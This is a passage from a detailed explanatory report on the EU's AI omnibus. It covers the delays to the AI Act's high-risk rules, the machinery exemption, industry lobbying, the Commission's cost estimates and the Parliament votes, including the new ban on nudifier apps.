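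The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology companies, called the omnibus's changes small but meaningful, and said that simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. By the alliance's figure, Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, and a lighter AI Act would help the foreign suppliers too. The alliance therefore wanted public authorities to favour European products when buying technology.

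CCIA Europe and the alliance also disagreed about who should get relief. CCIA Europe wanted the simplified documents and lower caps on fines for every company, arguing that a provider's size does not determine how dangerous its system is. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* replied in effect that large providers, unlike small companies, have compliance teams that can absorb the costs. CCIA Europe's premise is sound, but it doesn't follow that every company should get relief, because the same premise is equally consistent with giving relief to none.

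### Fixed or movable dates

With a fixed date, a company can plan when to hire staff, test its product and book an outside assessor, but the rules could take effect before the standards exist. Tying the date to the standards removes that risk, but the company then cannot know when the rules will bind it.

The Commission proposed a movable start date for the rules, with a final deadline. CCIA Europe called the mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and thought six months' notice was too short. Small companies were not united on the proposal either. The German AI Association, which speaks for many start-ups, objected that companies could not plan around a decision whose timing was up to the Commission. It wanted the law itself to set the date as 2 December 2027.

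The table shows when the rules would have started for the CV-sorting software under each approach. It assumes that the company is small and that the Commission would have taken its decision on the day the standards became available.

| Standards available on | Commission's proposal | Fixed date | Six months after standards | One year after standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
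| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 1 September 2028 |
| 1 June 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 December 2028 | 1 June 2029 |

The DIGITAL SME Alliance proposed the six-month rule as a minimum, and only for small companies. The telecommunications industry proposed the one-year rule. If the standards come later than August 2027, that rule would conflict with the industry's own request for a common date in August 2028.

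If the standards are very late, as in the last row, the Commission's proposal protects the company no better than a fixed date does. Only linking the rules' start to the standards with no deadline would have protected companies in that case, and it could also have left job applicants waiting indefinitely. For companies, the fixed date was never worse than the Commission's proposal, and it gave them extra time if the standards came early. Applicants lose out when that happens, because the rules start later than they need to.

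Lawmakers settled this point early. The Council's presidency had already replaced the trigger with fixed deadlines in its second compromise text, a change Denmark welcomed in comments published by the Council of the EU. A Parliament spokesperson later said negotiators hoped fixed dates would bring clarity and predictability, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026).

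The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that a provider who could not comply because a standard was missing might still be waiting for it when the new date arrives. DIGITALEUROPE accepted December 2027 as the starting date but said companies typically need at least 12 months after a standard is formally cited. If the cybersecurity standard takes until late April 2027, as the pace of EN 18286 suggests, companies will have about seven months.

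### Are products regulated twice?

Manufacturers objected to overlapping rules, a problem that changing the date could not fix. On 12 March 2026, 48 associations signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which describes companies as caught in a "double or even triple layer of regulation". Agence Europe's *Europe’s digital industry calls for greater flexibility in revision of AI Act* put the number at 45 and called them digital and telecommunications associations. But the signatories included associations representing makers of machine tools, construction equipment, medical devices, cars and trains. CCIA Europe, Connect Europe, the GSMA, SMEunited and the DIGITAL SME Alliance did not sign.

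A forklift might have an AI system that detects people and applies the emergency brake. Machinery law already requires the manufacturer to assess the risks, document the design and show that the vehicle is safe before selling it. If the braking system also counted as high-risk under the AI Act, the manufacturer would have to examine the training data, keep the system's records and meet the Act's other requirements. The signatories said that overlapping and possibly conflicting documents and assessments could delay certification. The maker of the surgical robot faced the same problem with medical device law.

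The associations asked lawmakers to move these products from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that the AI requirements would apply through product law instead of directly under the Act.

"Double regulation" is accurate if it means two sets of requirements, but the maker of the surgical robot goes through only one assessment procedure. It can also add the AI risks to its existing risk assessment and quality management system. According to recital 37 of the adopted law, the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it.

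DIGITALEUROPE had a better argument about the outside assessors. An organisation qualified to assess surgical robots under medical device law may not have the skills to assess AI, or want to apply for a second approval. There are already too few assessors, so a manufacturer could wait a long time even if the two laws were fully consistent. Raposo thinks this shortage could undo much of the benefit of the new single procedure.

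The letter's cost figures are less convincing. The signatories wrote that a small company could face initial costs of up to €319,000 for a high-risk system, or €600,000 with certification and staff. The lower figure comes from the Commission's original impact assessment and the higher one from a study for the German AI Association. Both are costs of complying with the AI Act, and neither shows how much of that work repeats what product law already requires. Niestadt gives the maximum in the same impact assessment as €10,000, so that figure and the €319,000 estimate must cover different things. The €319,000 estimate may include building a quality management system from nothing, which a medical device maker would not need to do.

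### From the joint letter to the machinery exemption

The Commission itself proposed moving medical devices to Section B on 16 December 2025, in a separate health bill presented four weeks after the AI omnibus. DIGITALEUROPE called this a "critical turning point" and wanted the same for every product in Annex I. This was a fair point, since the Commission had offered one industry a change that its omnibus did not offer to any.

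On 11 March, the day before the joint letter, AI safety organisations and experts, some of whom were helping to write the AI standards, warned against softening the rules for these products, according to MLex's *Safety bodies, experts warn against softening EU AI Act's overlap* (2026). Doctors feared that changes to medical device law could make the Act's safeguards inapplicable. Hospitals, which buy and use such devices, also objected. In April, the European hospital federation HOPE and other groups asked lawmakers to keep Section A to protect consumers and product safety, in their *Joint Open Letter AI Omnibus Annex I* (2026).

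The Parliament sided with the manufacturers. When its committees voted in March, its *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* included the argument that Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". The full Parliament's mandate of 26 March abolished Section A and moved all its laws, including those on medical devices, to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The joint letter had asked for this two weeks earlier.

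The Council would not accept this. Negotiators already agreed on the new dates when they met on 28 April, but the talks broke down over AI in regulated products, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Table.Media reported that the Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise, and that the two also disagreed about details of the ban on "nudifier" apps. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament, said "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while careful European companies faced "regulatory chaos", as quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

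In February, DIGITALEUROPE had dismissed as a "false dilemma" the idea that large amendments would endanger the delay. The danger proved real in the April talks, when the amendment manufacturers most wanted almost prevented the delay for every company. DIGITALEUROPE could reply that a separate bill would have avoided the risk. Other associations had more reason to want a quick deal. On 10 April, software and technology groups had called for a "swift agreement with simplification at its core" in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

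The compromise of 7 May moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices, toys, lifts and the other products in Section A. For the products that stayed, the negotiators added a way to remove duplicate requirements. The European Parliament and Council's side-by-side comparison, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows this addition in neither institution's mandate, so it came out of the talks.

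### What replaces the Act's duties for machinery

The adopted law exempts machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. The classification rule in Article 6(1) still applies, as do an article on real-world testing and some closing provisions. The Act's articles on sandboxes apply only once machinery law contains the AI requirements.

In place of the Act's duties, the European Parliament and Council ordered the Commission to write new health and safety requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation. It must do so by delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and the Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must also "ensure a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act and apply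 by 2 August 2028.

Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the new requirements. The forklift company can therefore use the same technical solutions as other companies without waiting for a second set of standards.

The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit for the products still in Section A. It may limit a duty only where product law already protects people at least as well, and only if overall protection does not fall.

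| | Forklift with AI braking | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI requirements will be | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, minus any duplicates |
| When they start | By 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| If the Commission misses its deadline | No new AI requirements until it acts | The Act's requirements apply in full |
| Duties of the employer or hospital under the AI Act | None as a high-risk deployer | High-risk deployer duties |

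Whether the Commission acts on time therefore matters much more for the forklift. Manufacturers have more to do if its rules for medical devices are late, but less if the machinery rules are. The Commission has already missed its deadline for the guidelines on high-risk classification.

### Does the exemption weaken protection?

EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and the other groups behind the joint paper of June 2026 called the transfer "a serious change". According to AlgorithmWatch's summary, they argued that the EU made the AI Act a general law because AI's harms "do not fit neatly into product safety boxes". Machinery law deals with physical safety, but AI in a machine can also set the pace of work, hand out tasks and monitor the people beside it.

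Some of these uses remain covered. A system that evaluates workers' performance is high-risk under Annex III, however machinery is regulated, and its rules start in December 2027. The law is less clear about a single system that both keeps a machine safe and monitors its operator. The groups have a stronger case about a machine that sets the pace of work without evaluating individuals. It may fall outside Annex III, and the new machinery rules will be health and safety requirements.

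In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver has no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They call the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" and point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

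The exemption did not create this limbo. Without it, the high-risk rules would still not have applied to the forklift until August 2028, the date for all Annex I products. From then on, the Machinery Regulation will also have to require record-keeping, if the Commission finishes its work on time. The exemption has a clearer effect on the employer's duties, such as providing competent oversight and informing workers before using the system, because lawmakers did not include these among the duties that the Commission must carry over. General workplace safety law still binds the employer, but it was not written for AI.

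Ståhl and Romani also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could one day exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The omnibus adjusted the definition, and in *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects that fewer systems may count as high-risk as a result. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Emergency braking clearly meets this test, while software that only makes a forklift more efficient does not. The definition also still covers any component whose failure would endanger people, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by calling its braking system "driver assistance".

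Industry replied that product law still applies. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that building AI requirements into product laws "preserves safety, avoids duplication" and keeps the existing assessment systems intact. This is right for the forklift's brakes and steering, because no manufacturer may sell an unsafe machine during the delay. The argument is weaker for training data and record-keeping, since lawmakers would not have ordered the Commission to add such requirements if machinery law had already contained them all. Whether forklift drivers end up as well protected as they would have been under the AI Act depends mostly on a text that the Commission has until August 2028 to put in place.

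## Who asked for the changes, and did the Commission justify them?

European companies, several governments and large American technology firms had all asked for a delay before the Commission proposed one. Some of its other proposals closely matched requests from Big Tech, though that alone doesn't prove influence. Critics have a stronger case against how the Commission prepared the bill. It carried out no impact assessment, and almost all the savings it promised came from abolishing one duty and postponing others.

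### Who wanted a delay

The campaign to cut EU rules goes back to a September 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. As Niestadt explains, Draghi argued that accumulated regulation raised companies' costs and kept new firms out of markets, and asked for special consideration for small and medium-sized companies and mid-caps. The Commission published its simplification programme on 11 February 2025, the same day US Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The programme was therefore not a response to his speech, although American pressure may have affected what the Commission later put into it.

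At the ministers' meeting of 6 June 2025, Poland and Czechia pressed for a delay, while Spain warned against deregulation. Bertuzzi reported that the ministers were reacting to the late standards and to mounting pressure from the US government.

Big Tech was not alone in asking for a delay. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. On 16 September Draghi said that the high-risk stage should wait until the EU better understood its drawbacks. In October the leaders of the 27 member states called for "ambitious simplification packages", including on digital rules.

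American technology companies wanted a delay, and the US government supported them. The public evidence shows general US pressure for lighter rules, but it doesn't connect any particular article of the omnibus to an American request.

### What the lobbying evidence shows

On 14 January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, published the most detailed evidence for the charge about Big Tech. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares eight proposed changes with the published positions of technology companies and their associations. Five concern privacy and cookies, which the other omnibus bill covers. The table shows the three that concern the AI Act.

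| Subject | What companies and associations asked for | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Dot Europe: no registration of systems exempt under Article 6(3). DIGITALEUROPE: no mandatory registration or databases at all | No registration of exempt systems |
| Start of the high-risk rules | CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE: at least 12 months after the support tools or standards. Meta: a pause of the whole Act | 6 or 12 months after the support tools, with a final deadline |
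| Sensitive data against bias | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council: extend the exception to all AI systems and general-purpose models | The same extension, with a looser legal test |

The Commission's proposals match industry requests most closely on sensitive data, where they are almost exactly what Google requested, and on registration, where they do what Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, wanted. On the delay, the Commission gave the associations less than they asked for. The late standards are also an obvious alternative to lobbying as an explanation for the delay.

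Resemblance can't show who influenced whom, because two parties can reach the same position separately or both take it from a third. To show influence, the researchers would need evidence such as a draft that changed after a meeting, or an internal note giving a company's request as the reason for a change. They came closest on the privacy bill, where they found that the German government had lobbied for limits on people's right to see their own data, and that Google had sent the government a paper with a similar request in August 2025. But Google's suggested wording differed from the Commission's.

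The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied both omnibus bills, lists requests the Commission received before making its proposal. They include a wider exception for sensitive data, the change from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and relief from registering exempt systems. The document attributes the request for the looser test specifically to businesses. So the Commission knew that companies wanted these changes and used their complaints to support its case. This is ordinary lobbying and doesn't mean that the companies wrote the bill.

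The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) goes too far in saying that "it looks very much like the tech industry did the drafting". It suggests that industry filled a gap left by skipped consultations, but Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took all their AI Act quotations in the table from replies to the Commission's own call for evidence.

The two groups also found that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. These figures cover lobbying on every EU digital law, so they show how much the industry could spend on access, but not what that spending achieved on the AI omnibus.

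Big Tech also failed to get several things it wanted. The Commission did not pause the whole Act, as Meta had asked, or abolish the databases. Several large businesses, especially non-European ones, wanted to change the threshold at which general-purpose models face stricter rules, but the bill kept it the same. The bill also gave the AI Office more power over the largest developers. Many governments had requested this because they lacked the staff to supervise those developers' systems themselves.

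### How people answered the consultation

The Commission's call for evidence on the digital omnibus ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and drew a total of 512 replies on AI, data, cookies and cybersecurity. Business associations sent 35.9% of them, individual companies 27.2%, and non-governmental organisations, trade unions and consumer groups together about 13%. Businesses usually dominate consultations on technical rules, so the number of replies is a poor measure of what the public wanted, and the reasons respondents gave are more useful.

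Most businesses that commented on the high-risk rules, especially large ones, wanted a later start. Some suggested a grace period, usually of a year, in which companies would face no penalties. Others wanted the rules to start 6 to 24 months after the standards were published, and some wanted different dates for different sectors. Almost all the non-governmental organisations opposed a delay, arguing that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

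Many small companies, by contrast, asked for guidance, practical tools and subsidised assessments, and did not necessarily want the law changed. The Commission also ran a separate panel for small companies, which drew 106 replies. The difficulty they reported most often with the AI Act was uncertainty about which rules applied to them (30%), ahead of access to standards, guidance and other tools (18%). A delay does little to resolve that uncertainty, for example about whether a company's CV-sorting software is high-risk.

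An earlier consultation, in spring 2025, supports the Commission's diagnosis. Of the responding companies that develop AI, 77.5% named the lack of standards, guidance and similar tools as their main obstacle. The consultations confirmed that companies needed more support, but not whether the EU should provide it faster or start the rules later. EDRi preferred faster support, and many small companies seem to have preferred it too.

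Niestadt calls the consultations "quite brief". The Commission published its bill 36 days after the call for evidence closed. According to a Politico report that IAPP cited in late September, the Commission was already considering a pause of six or 12 months for the high-risk rules while the call was still open. Respondents could not comment on the trigger mechanism or the final deadlines because the Commission had not yet published them.

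### The missing impact assessment

An impact assessment compares several ways of solving a problem, including doing nothing, and estimates who would gain and lose from each. The Commission made no separate assessment for the AI omnibus, saying the amendments were "technical in nature".

The Commission's own rules make the lack of an impact assessment hard to defend. According to Niestadt, its handbook on law-making calls for an assessment when a proposal is likely to have major effects and whenever the Commission "has a choice between alternative policy options". It had a choice here, since businesses alone had suggested three kinds of postponement. An agreement between the EU institutions, quoted by the European Ombudsman, also requires an assessment for initiatives with "significant economic, environmental or social impacts". Under the same agreement, initiatives in the Commission's work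 programme should have one "as a general rule", and the Commission had announced the digital omnibus in its 2025 programme.

The word "technical" fits parts of the bill, such as the single application for assessment bodies, but not the removal of a duty that already applied to companies across the economy. The European Commission acknowledged in its working document that the later start could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. It weighed this against the risk that the rules would be unworkable or extremely costly for companies, and concluded in a single paragraph that the delay was "proportionate". In that paragraph, the Commission treated the loss as temporary and didn't mention the systems that grandfathering would exempt for good.

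A full assessment could have compared the proposal with a fixed date, with starting the transparency duties on time, or with a delay that left the grandfathering cut-off unchanged. The Commission had little time, because the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The Commission's own procedures allow it to skip an assessment in urgent cases, but it did not cite urgency as its reason for doing so.

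The Commission's evidence on AI literacy was also thin. It said it had found that the duty "does not achieve its objective", but the survey figures it gave cover what companies spent and how unsure they were of the requirement, not whether staff understood AI any better. Nobody had properly assessed the duty's costs before it became law either, because the Parliament and the Council added it during the original negotiations, after the AI Act's impact assessment.

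The European Ombudsman does not seem to have made any finding on the AI omnibus. In November 2025, days after the Commission published the bill, she did find maladministration in what she called "the Omnibus case", but that case concerned a different omnibus, on companies' sustainability duties. Her finding also covered proposals on farm policy and migrant smuggling, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries by the Ombudsman into AI matters, none about the AI omnibus.

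In those three cases the Commission had skipped steps, citing urgency. The Ombudsman objected that the Commission's rules did not define urgency, so its leaders could treat almost anything as urgent. A similar objection applies to the word "technical" if the Commission can use it for any amendment it likes. But the Commission prepared the AI omnibus more carefully in some ways. It held an open call for evidence and published its analysis with the bill, whereas in the other cases the Ombudsman criticised it for publishing such documents late and failing to consult a balanced range of people.

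### Where the €429.5 million comes from

The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, but it could quantify the savings from only four of the changes.

| Change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Later high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
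| Relief for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

At the upper figure, literacy and the delay make up over 99% of the total. The working document also gives a higher total of €433.2 million, which includes €3.7 million that public authorities would save.

The Commission based its estimate of the literacy saving on the 13.5% of EU companies with ten or more employees that use AI, and assumed an average cost of €1,000 per company. In a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, 36% put their yearly literacy costs at up to €10,000. The Commission reasoned that the average would be much lower, because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many companies would train their staff anyway. That is sensible, but the survey doesn't support €1,000 in particular.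 If the true average were €200, the saving would fall to about €45 million.

The 34% comes from the same survey, which had 44 respondents. One question was how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards, and the percentages the Commission reports are possible only if 15 or 30 people answered it. One can reproduce the 34% by taking the midpoint of each range, counting "over 80%" as 80%, and treating the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those people out would raise the average to about 57%. The Commission may therefore have underestimated the extra cost, but it had too few answers to be confident either way.

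The Commission's table lists the saving from the delay as recurring and gives no end date, although the saving lasts only until the standards exist. Suppose the CV-sorting company would spend €10,000 a year on compliance with standards in place and €13,400 without them. Delaying the rules until the standards are ready saves the company €3,400 for each year it would otherwise have had to comply without them. Once the standards exist, it spends €10,000 a year under either timetable.

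The calculation also leaves out the €10,000 that the company doesn't spend while the rules are postponed. That makes sense if the company will have to pay it later. But the company may never have to pay if it sells its software before December 2027 and grandfathering exempts the software.

These figures support the critics. More than half of the upper total, and about three quarters of the lower one, came from abolishing the literacy duty. The Commission called the registration of exempt systems a "disproportionate" burden, yet it calculated that registration would take a company two and a half hours and cost €100, which is very little to save in return for hiding these systems from the public.

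The Commission's press release also said that relief for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year. In the working document, the relief for small mid-caps saves only €2.5 million, but adding the saving from ending the literacy duty brings the total to €225.25 million. The Commission therefore seems to have counted that saving as relief for smaller companies, although the duty applied to companies of every size.

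The estimate also supports the Commission's case. It spreads the literacy saving over more than 200,000 companies, most of which are not Big Tech. The delay saves companies the cost of working without standards, and it does so without removing the requirements. The other changes make up only a small share of the estimated saving, but the Commission could not put a figure on many of them, such as simpler quality management for small companies, so the small share doesn't show that the bill contained almost no real simplification. But the Commission also put no figure on what applicants and borrowers would lose, so the estimate can't show whether the changes were worth making.

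The estimated saving of €429.5 million does not apply to the law that the Parliament and the Council adopted. Companies must still support their staff's AI literacy, so they will save less than €222.75 million on that requirement. They must also still register exempt systems. The saving from the delay was calculated as if the rules would start when standards and other support were ready, but they now start on fixed dates. If the standards arrive in mid-2027, the remaining months of delay save nothing under the Commission's formula. If some are still missing in December 2027, companies will pay the extra costs that the delay was meant to prevent.

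## How did members of the European Parliament divide?

On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI omnibus by 569 votes to 45. In June it approved the final law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Most of the abstentions came from groups on the right, whose members thought the law did too little to cut regulation. Most Socialists and Greens voted for it, although the Socialists had opposed any delay in November 2025 and the Greens called the bill an attempt at deregulation.

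By then the bill included a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nude images. The ban, which the Commission had not proposed, gave members who disliked the delay a reason to vote for the package.

### The two co-rapporteurs

A rapporteur is the member who leads the Parliament's work on a bill, and the other political groups appoint "shadow rapporteurs" to negotiate for them. Two committees shared the AI omnibus, so it had two co-rapporteurs. In January 2026 the internal market committee (IMCO) chose Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group. The civil liberties committee (LIBE) chose Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe. Both already sat on the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, which McNamara co-chaired, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew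 Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026).

Kokalari promised to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules". *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that McNamara said he would not act hastily, although the Commission wanted a quick review. The Parliament had a position ten weeks later and could hardly have taken much longer, because the high-risk rules were due to start in August.

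In a resolution of September 2025, Niestadt notes, members of the Parliament urged the Commission to prepare an impact assessment for every legislative proposal and said that simplification must not weaken digital rights or consumer protection. The Commission proposed the AI omnibus two months later without an impact assessment, but members still went ahead with it.

### The hearing of 26 January

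The civil liberties committee questioned Commission officials about both omnibus bills on 26 January. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that McNamara said many of the changes mirrored requests from American Big Tech companies. Governments usually justified a delay by saying it was hard to find enough resources for enforcement, but McNamara asked how far the companies' demands had influenced them.

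He also asked "what precedent this sets for the European Union", and whether EU laws would now stand only until powerful lobby groups or powerful countries outside the EU objected to them.

Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in the Commission's technology department, replied that the proposal followed months of consultation and that the Commission had listened to European businesses' concerns. She also cited the Draghi report on competitiveness. Her answer was fair on the delay, since the heads of Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies had publicly asked for one. It was less convincing on registration and sensitive data, where the proposal came closest to what Dot Europe and Google had requested.

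Nikolay does not seem to have answered the question about precedent directly, but her explanation of the delay suggests an answer. She said the Commission wanted everyone to be ready when the rules started to apply. If that was the real reason, the delay sets only a narrow precedent that the EU may postpone a law when the tools for complying with it are late. If the Commission was giving in to pressure, any law with a long transition period becomes a target for similar pressure. McNamara's concern therefore depends on the Commission's motives, which the public evidence doesn't establish.

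Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Socialist, said "there has to be a record" of the thinking that led the Commission to review laws that had "not actually entered into force". He wanted the Commission to produce communications showing that it had reached its conclusion by itself. The AI Act, which had taken years to negotiate, had been in force since August 2024, but its high-risk rules did not yet apply.

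Nikolay, who had worked on the GDPR negotiations, answered that the privacy law's history showed the dangers of a fragmented approach. She saw the missing standards as a sign that the AI Act would run into similar trouble. The EU could "be blind to that", she said, or deal with the problem in advance.

This is a good answer to the complaint about timing, because lawmakers cannot usefully postpone a rule after it has started to apply. But it doesn't explain why the Commission also wanted to abolish the AI literacy duty, which had applied for almost a year. Andrews also doesn't report that Nikolay offered any of the records López Aguilar had requested.

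Another exchange shows how easily people confused the two omnibus bills. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member who was leading work on the data bill, objected to letting AI systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. In her view, this implied that AI handles such data more safely than other technology and needs fewer safeguards, so the GDPR would no longer treat all technologies alike. Ana Gallego Torres, head of the Commission's justice department, replied that companies training AI models on personal data would still have to show a "legitimate interest". That rule belongs to the data bill and concerns training models, whereas Kaljurand's objection was about correcting bias.

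### From the February amendments to the March compromise

In February, while members were working on the co-rapporteurs' draft report, much of the resistance was to the Commission's powers. Szczepanski reported that the Commission wanted to control when the high-risk rules would start and to centralise supervision in its AI Office. Several amendments aimed to limit or remove these powers. The committees set fixed dates instead of letting the Commission decide when the rules would start, but the AI Office still gained most of the powers that the Commission had proposed for it.

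The committees for legal affairs, transport and culture also gave opinions (European Parliament, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, the German Green who called the grandfathering exemption a loophole, drafted the legal affairs opinion. The exemption remained in the law.

By 5 March most of the shadow rapporteurs favoured delaying the high-risk rules, according to Table.Media. On 18 March the two committees adopted their joint position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. McNamara said he was glad the compromise was acceptable to a majority that included "at least the centrist parties".

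Kokalari argued for the delay in the European Parliament's press release that day, saying that companies needed predictable rules without overlaps. "Companies now need clarity on whether they are high risk or not," she said. The fixed dates made the rules more predictable, but only the Commission's late classification guidelines could give companies that clarity.

In June she went further and told the full Parliament, "We have over-regulated Europe," as Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reported. She also said that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", which overstates what the law does, since the bans and the rules on general-purpose models continued to apply. The European Parliament's press release containing her remark also states that most of the Act's provisions would start to apply on 2 August 2026.

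McNamara defended the same law differently, telling the chamber that the aim was legal certainty, which meant moving some deadlines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture". Kokalari argued that Europe has too many rules, which would make postponing them at best a first step towards removing some. McNamara's defence implies that the rules are sound but companies lack the tools to follow them, in which case a delay would be enough. Both could claim the text as a success, though it did not settle which view was right.

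### The Socialists' change of position

Six leading members of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, wrote to Virkkunen eight days before the Commission published its proposal. One of them was Brando Benifei, a rapporteur for the original AI Act. In the S&D Group's *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025), they said the group "firmly opposes any delay" because it would create legal uncertainty and expose people to the harms the Act was meant to prevent. They wanted the standards and guidance finished quickly instead.

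Their only "red line" on the AI Act was Article 27. It requires certain deployers, such as public authorities and banks that score borrowers, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The table compares the group's main demands with the result.

| The Socialists' position in November 2025 | The adopted law |
|---|---|
| No delay | Delays of 16 and 12 months |
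| Do not remove Article 27 | Article 27 stays |
| No change to the Act's scope or definitions | Machinery leaves the direct rules, and the definition of "safety component" changes |
| More AI literacy | A weaker duty on companies |
| No weaker registration duties | The duty stays, with a shorter entry |
| Concern about wider use of sensitive data | Wider use, but only where strictly necessary |

In June, 114 of the 129 Socialists who took part voted for the law. They had kept Article 27 and most of the registration duty but lost on the delay, the issue on which they had taken the firmest position in their letter.

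Timing is one likely reason. In November the Socialists could argue that a delay would create uncertainty and that faster work on the standards was the better solution. By spring it was clear that the standards would not be ready by August. If the bill were rejected, the high-risk rules would apply without them, so the group's concern about legal certainty now favoured the delay.

The red line held better than Naranjo suggests. The new text lets a deployer refer to its data protection assessment when carrying out its Article 27 assessment. Naranjo fears that companies will treat the narrower data protection assessment as sufficient. But ECNL had recommended this kind of cross-reference, and points out that deployers must still assess effects on fundamental rights. It was more worried that lawmakers would replace one assessment with the other, or drop Article 27 altogether, as some in industry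 wanted.

### The ban on nudifier apps

Around the turn of the year, people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make sexualised images of real women and children, which then spread on the platform. Agence Europe put the number in the millions. None of the eight bans in the original Act covered systems that make such images.

The Green group, Greens/EFA, took the initiative in adding a ban on AI "nudifiers" during the committee negotiations, according to its *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU* (2026). Kim van Sparrentak, the group's negotiator in the internal market committee, said that "we had to push hard against Conservatives" to get it. The Parliament's position in March would have banned systems that create or alter intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It exempted systems with effective measures to stop users from doing this, according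 to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The final ban also covers child sexual abuse material and extends to video and audio. Providers may not sell a system that can produce such content unless they have built in adequate technical safeguards, and deployers may not use a system to produce it. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and a breach carries the same maximum fine as the Act's other bans.

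An app made to undress people in photos can hardly satisfy these rules, because adequate safeguards would stop it from doing that. A general image generator can stay on the market if it reliably refuses such requests. Whether a product like Grok complies therefore depends largely on how strictly regulators interpret "adequate".

The ban on nudifier apps made agreement easier because it was in the same bill as the delay, so members who wanted the ban before the end of the year had to accept the delay too. The centre-right had little reason to oppose the ban, since few reputable companies depend on selling such apps, and Kokalari listed it among the law's achievements.

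In March, the Greens described the Commission's bill as deregulation "under the pretext of cutting red tape", but called the nudifier ban a significant addition. In June, Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026) quoted van Sparrentak as saying that the group had turned an "attempt at weakening AI rules into a Green win". She also claimed that the Greens had kept Big Tech's attempts at deregulation "to a minimum", so the ban was probably not their only reason for voting yes.

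EDRi accepted that the harms were "real and severe" but objected that lawmakers had inserted the ban at the last minute into a bill presented as technical simplification. EDRi has a point about method, because a new ban is not a technical simplification. The AI Act already has a procedure for reviewing the list of banned practices, but under it the Commission only considers whether the list needs changing. Lawmakers would still have needed a bill to add the ban, so that route would almost certainly have taken longer.

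### What the Parliament rejected in March

The full Parliament voted on its negotiating position on 26 March without a debate, according to Szczepanski. The final count was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, but the detailed results in the European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026) show more about the divisions.

The Left, Parliament's most left-wing group, tried to remove the extra time that existing generative systems would get to mark their output, but lost by 540 votes to 67. Its amendments to the articles on grandfathering and starting dates received 76 and 66 votes. None of its proposals put to a roll call received more than 90.

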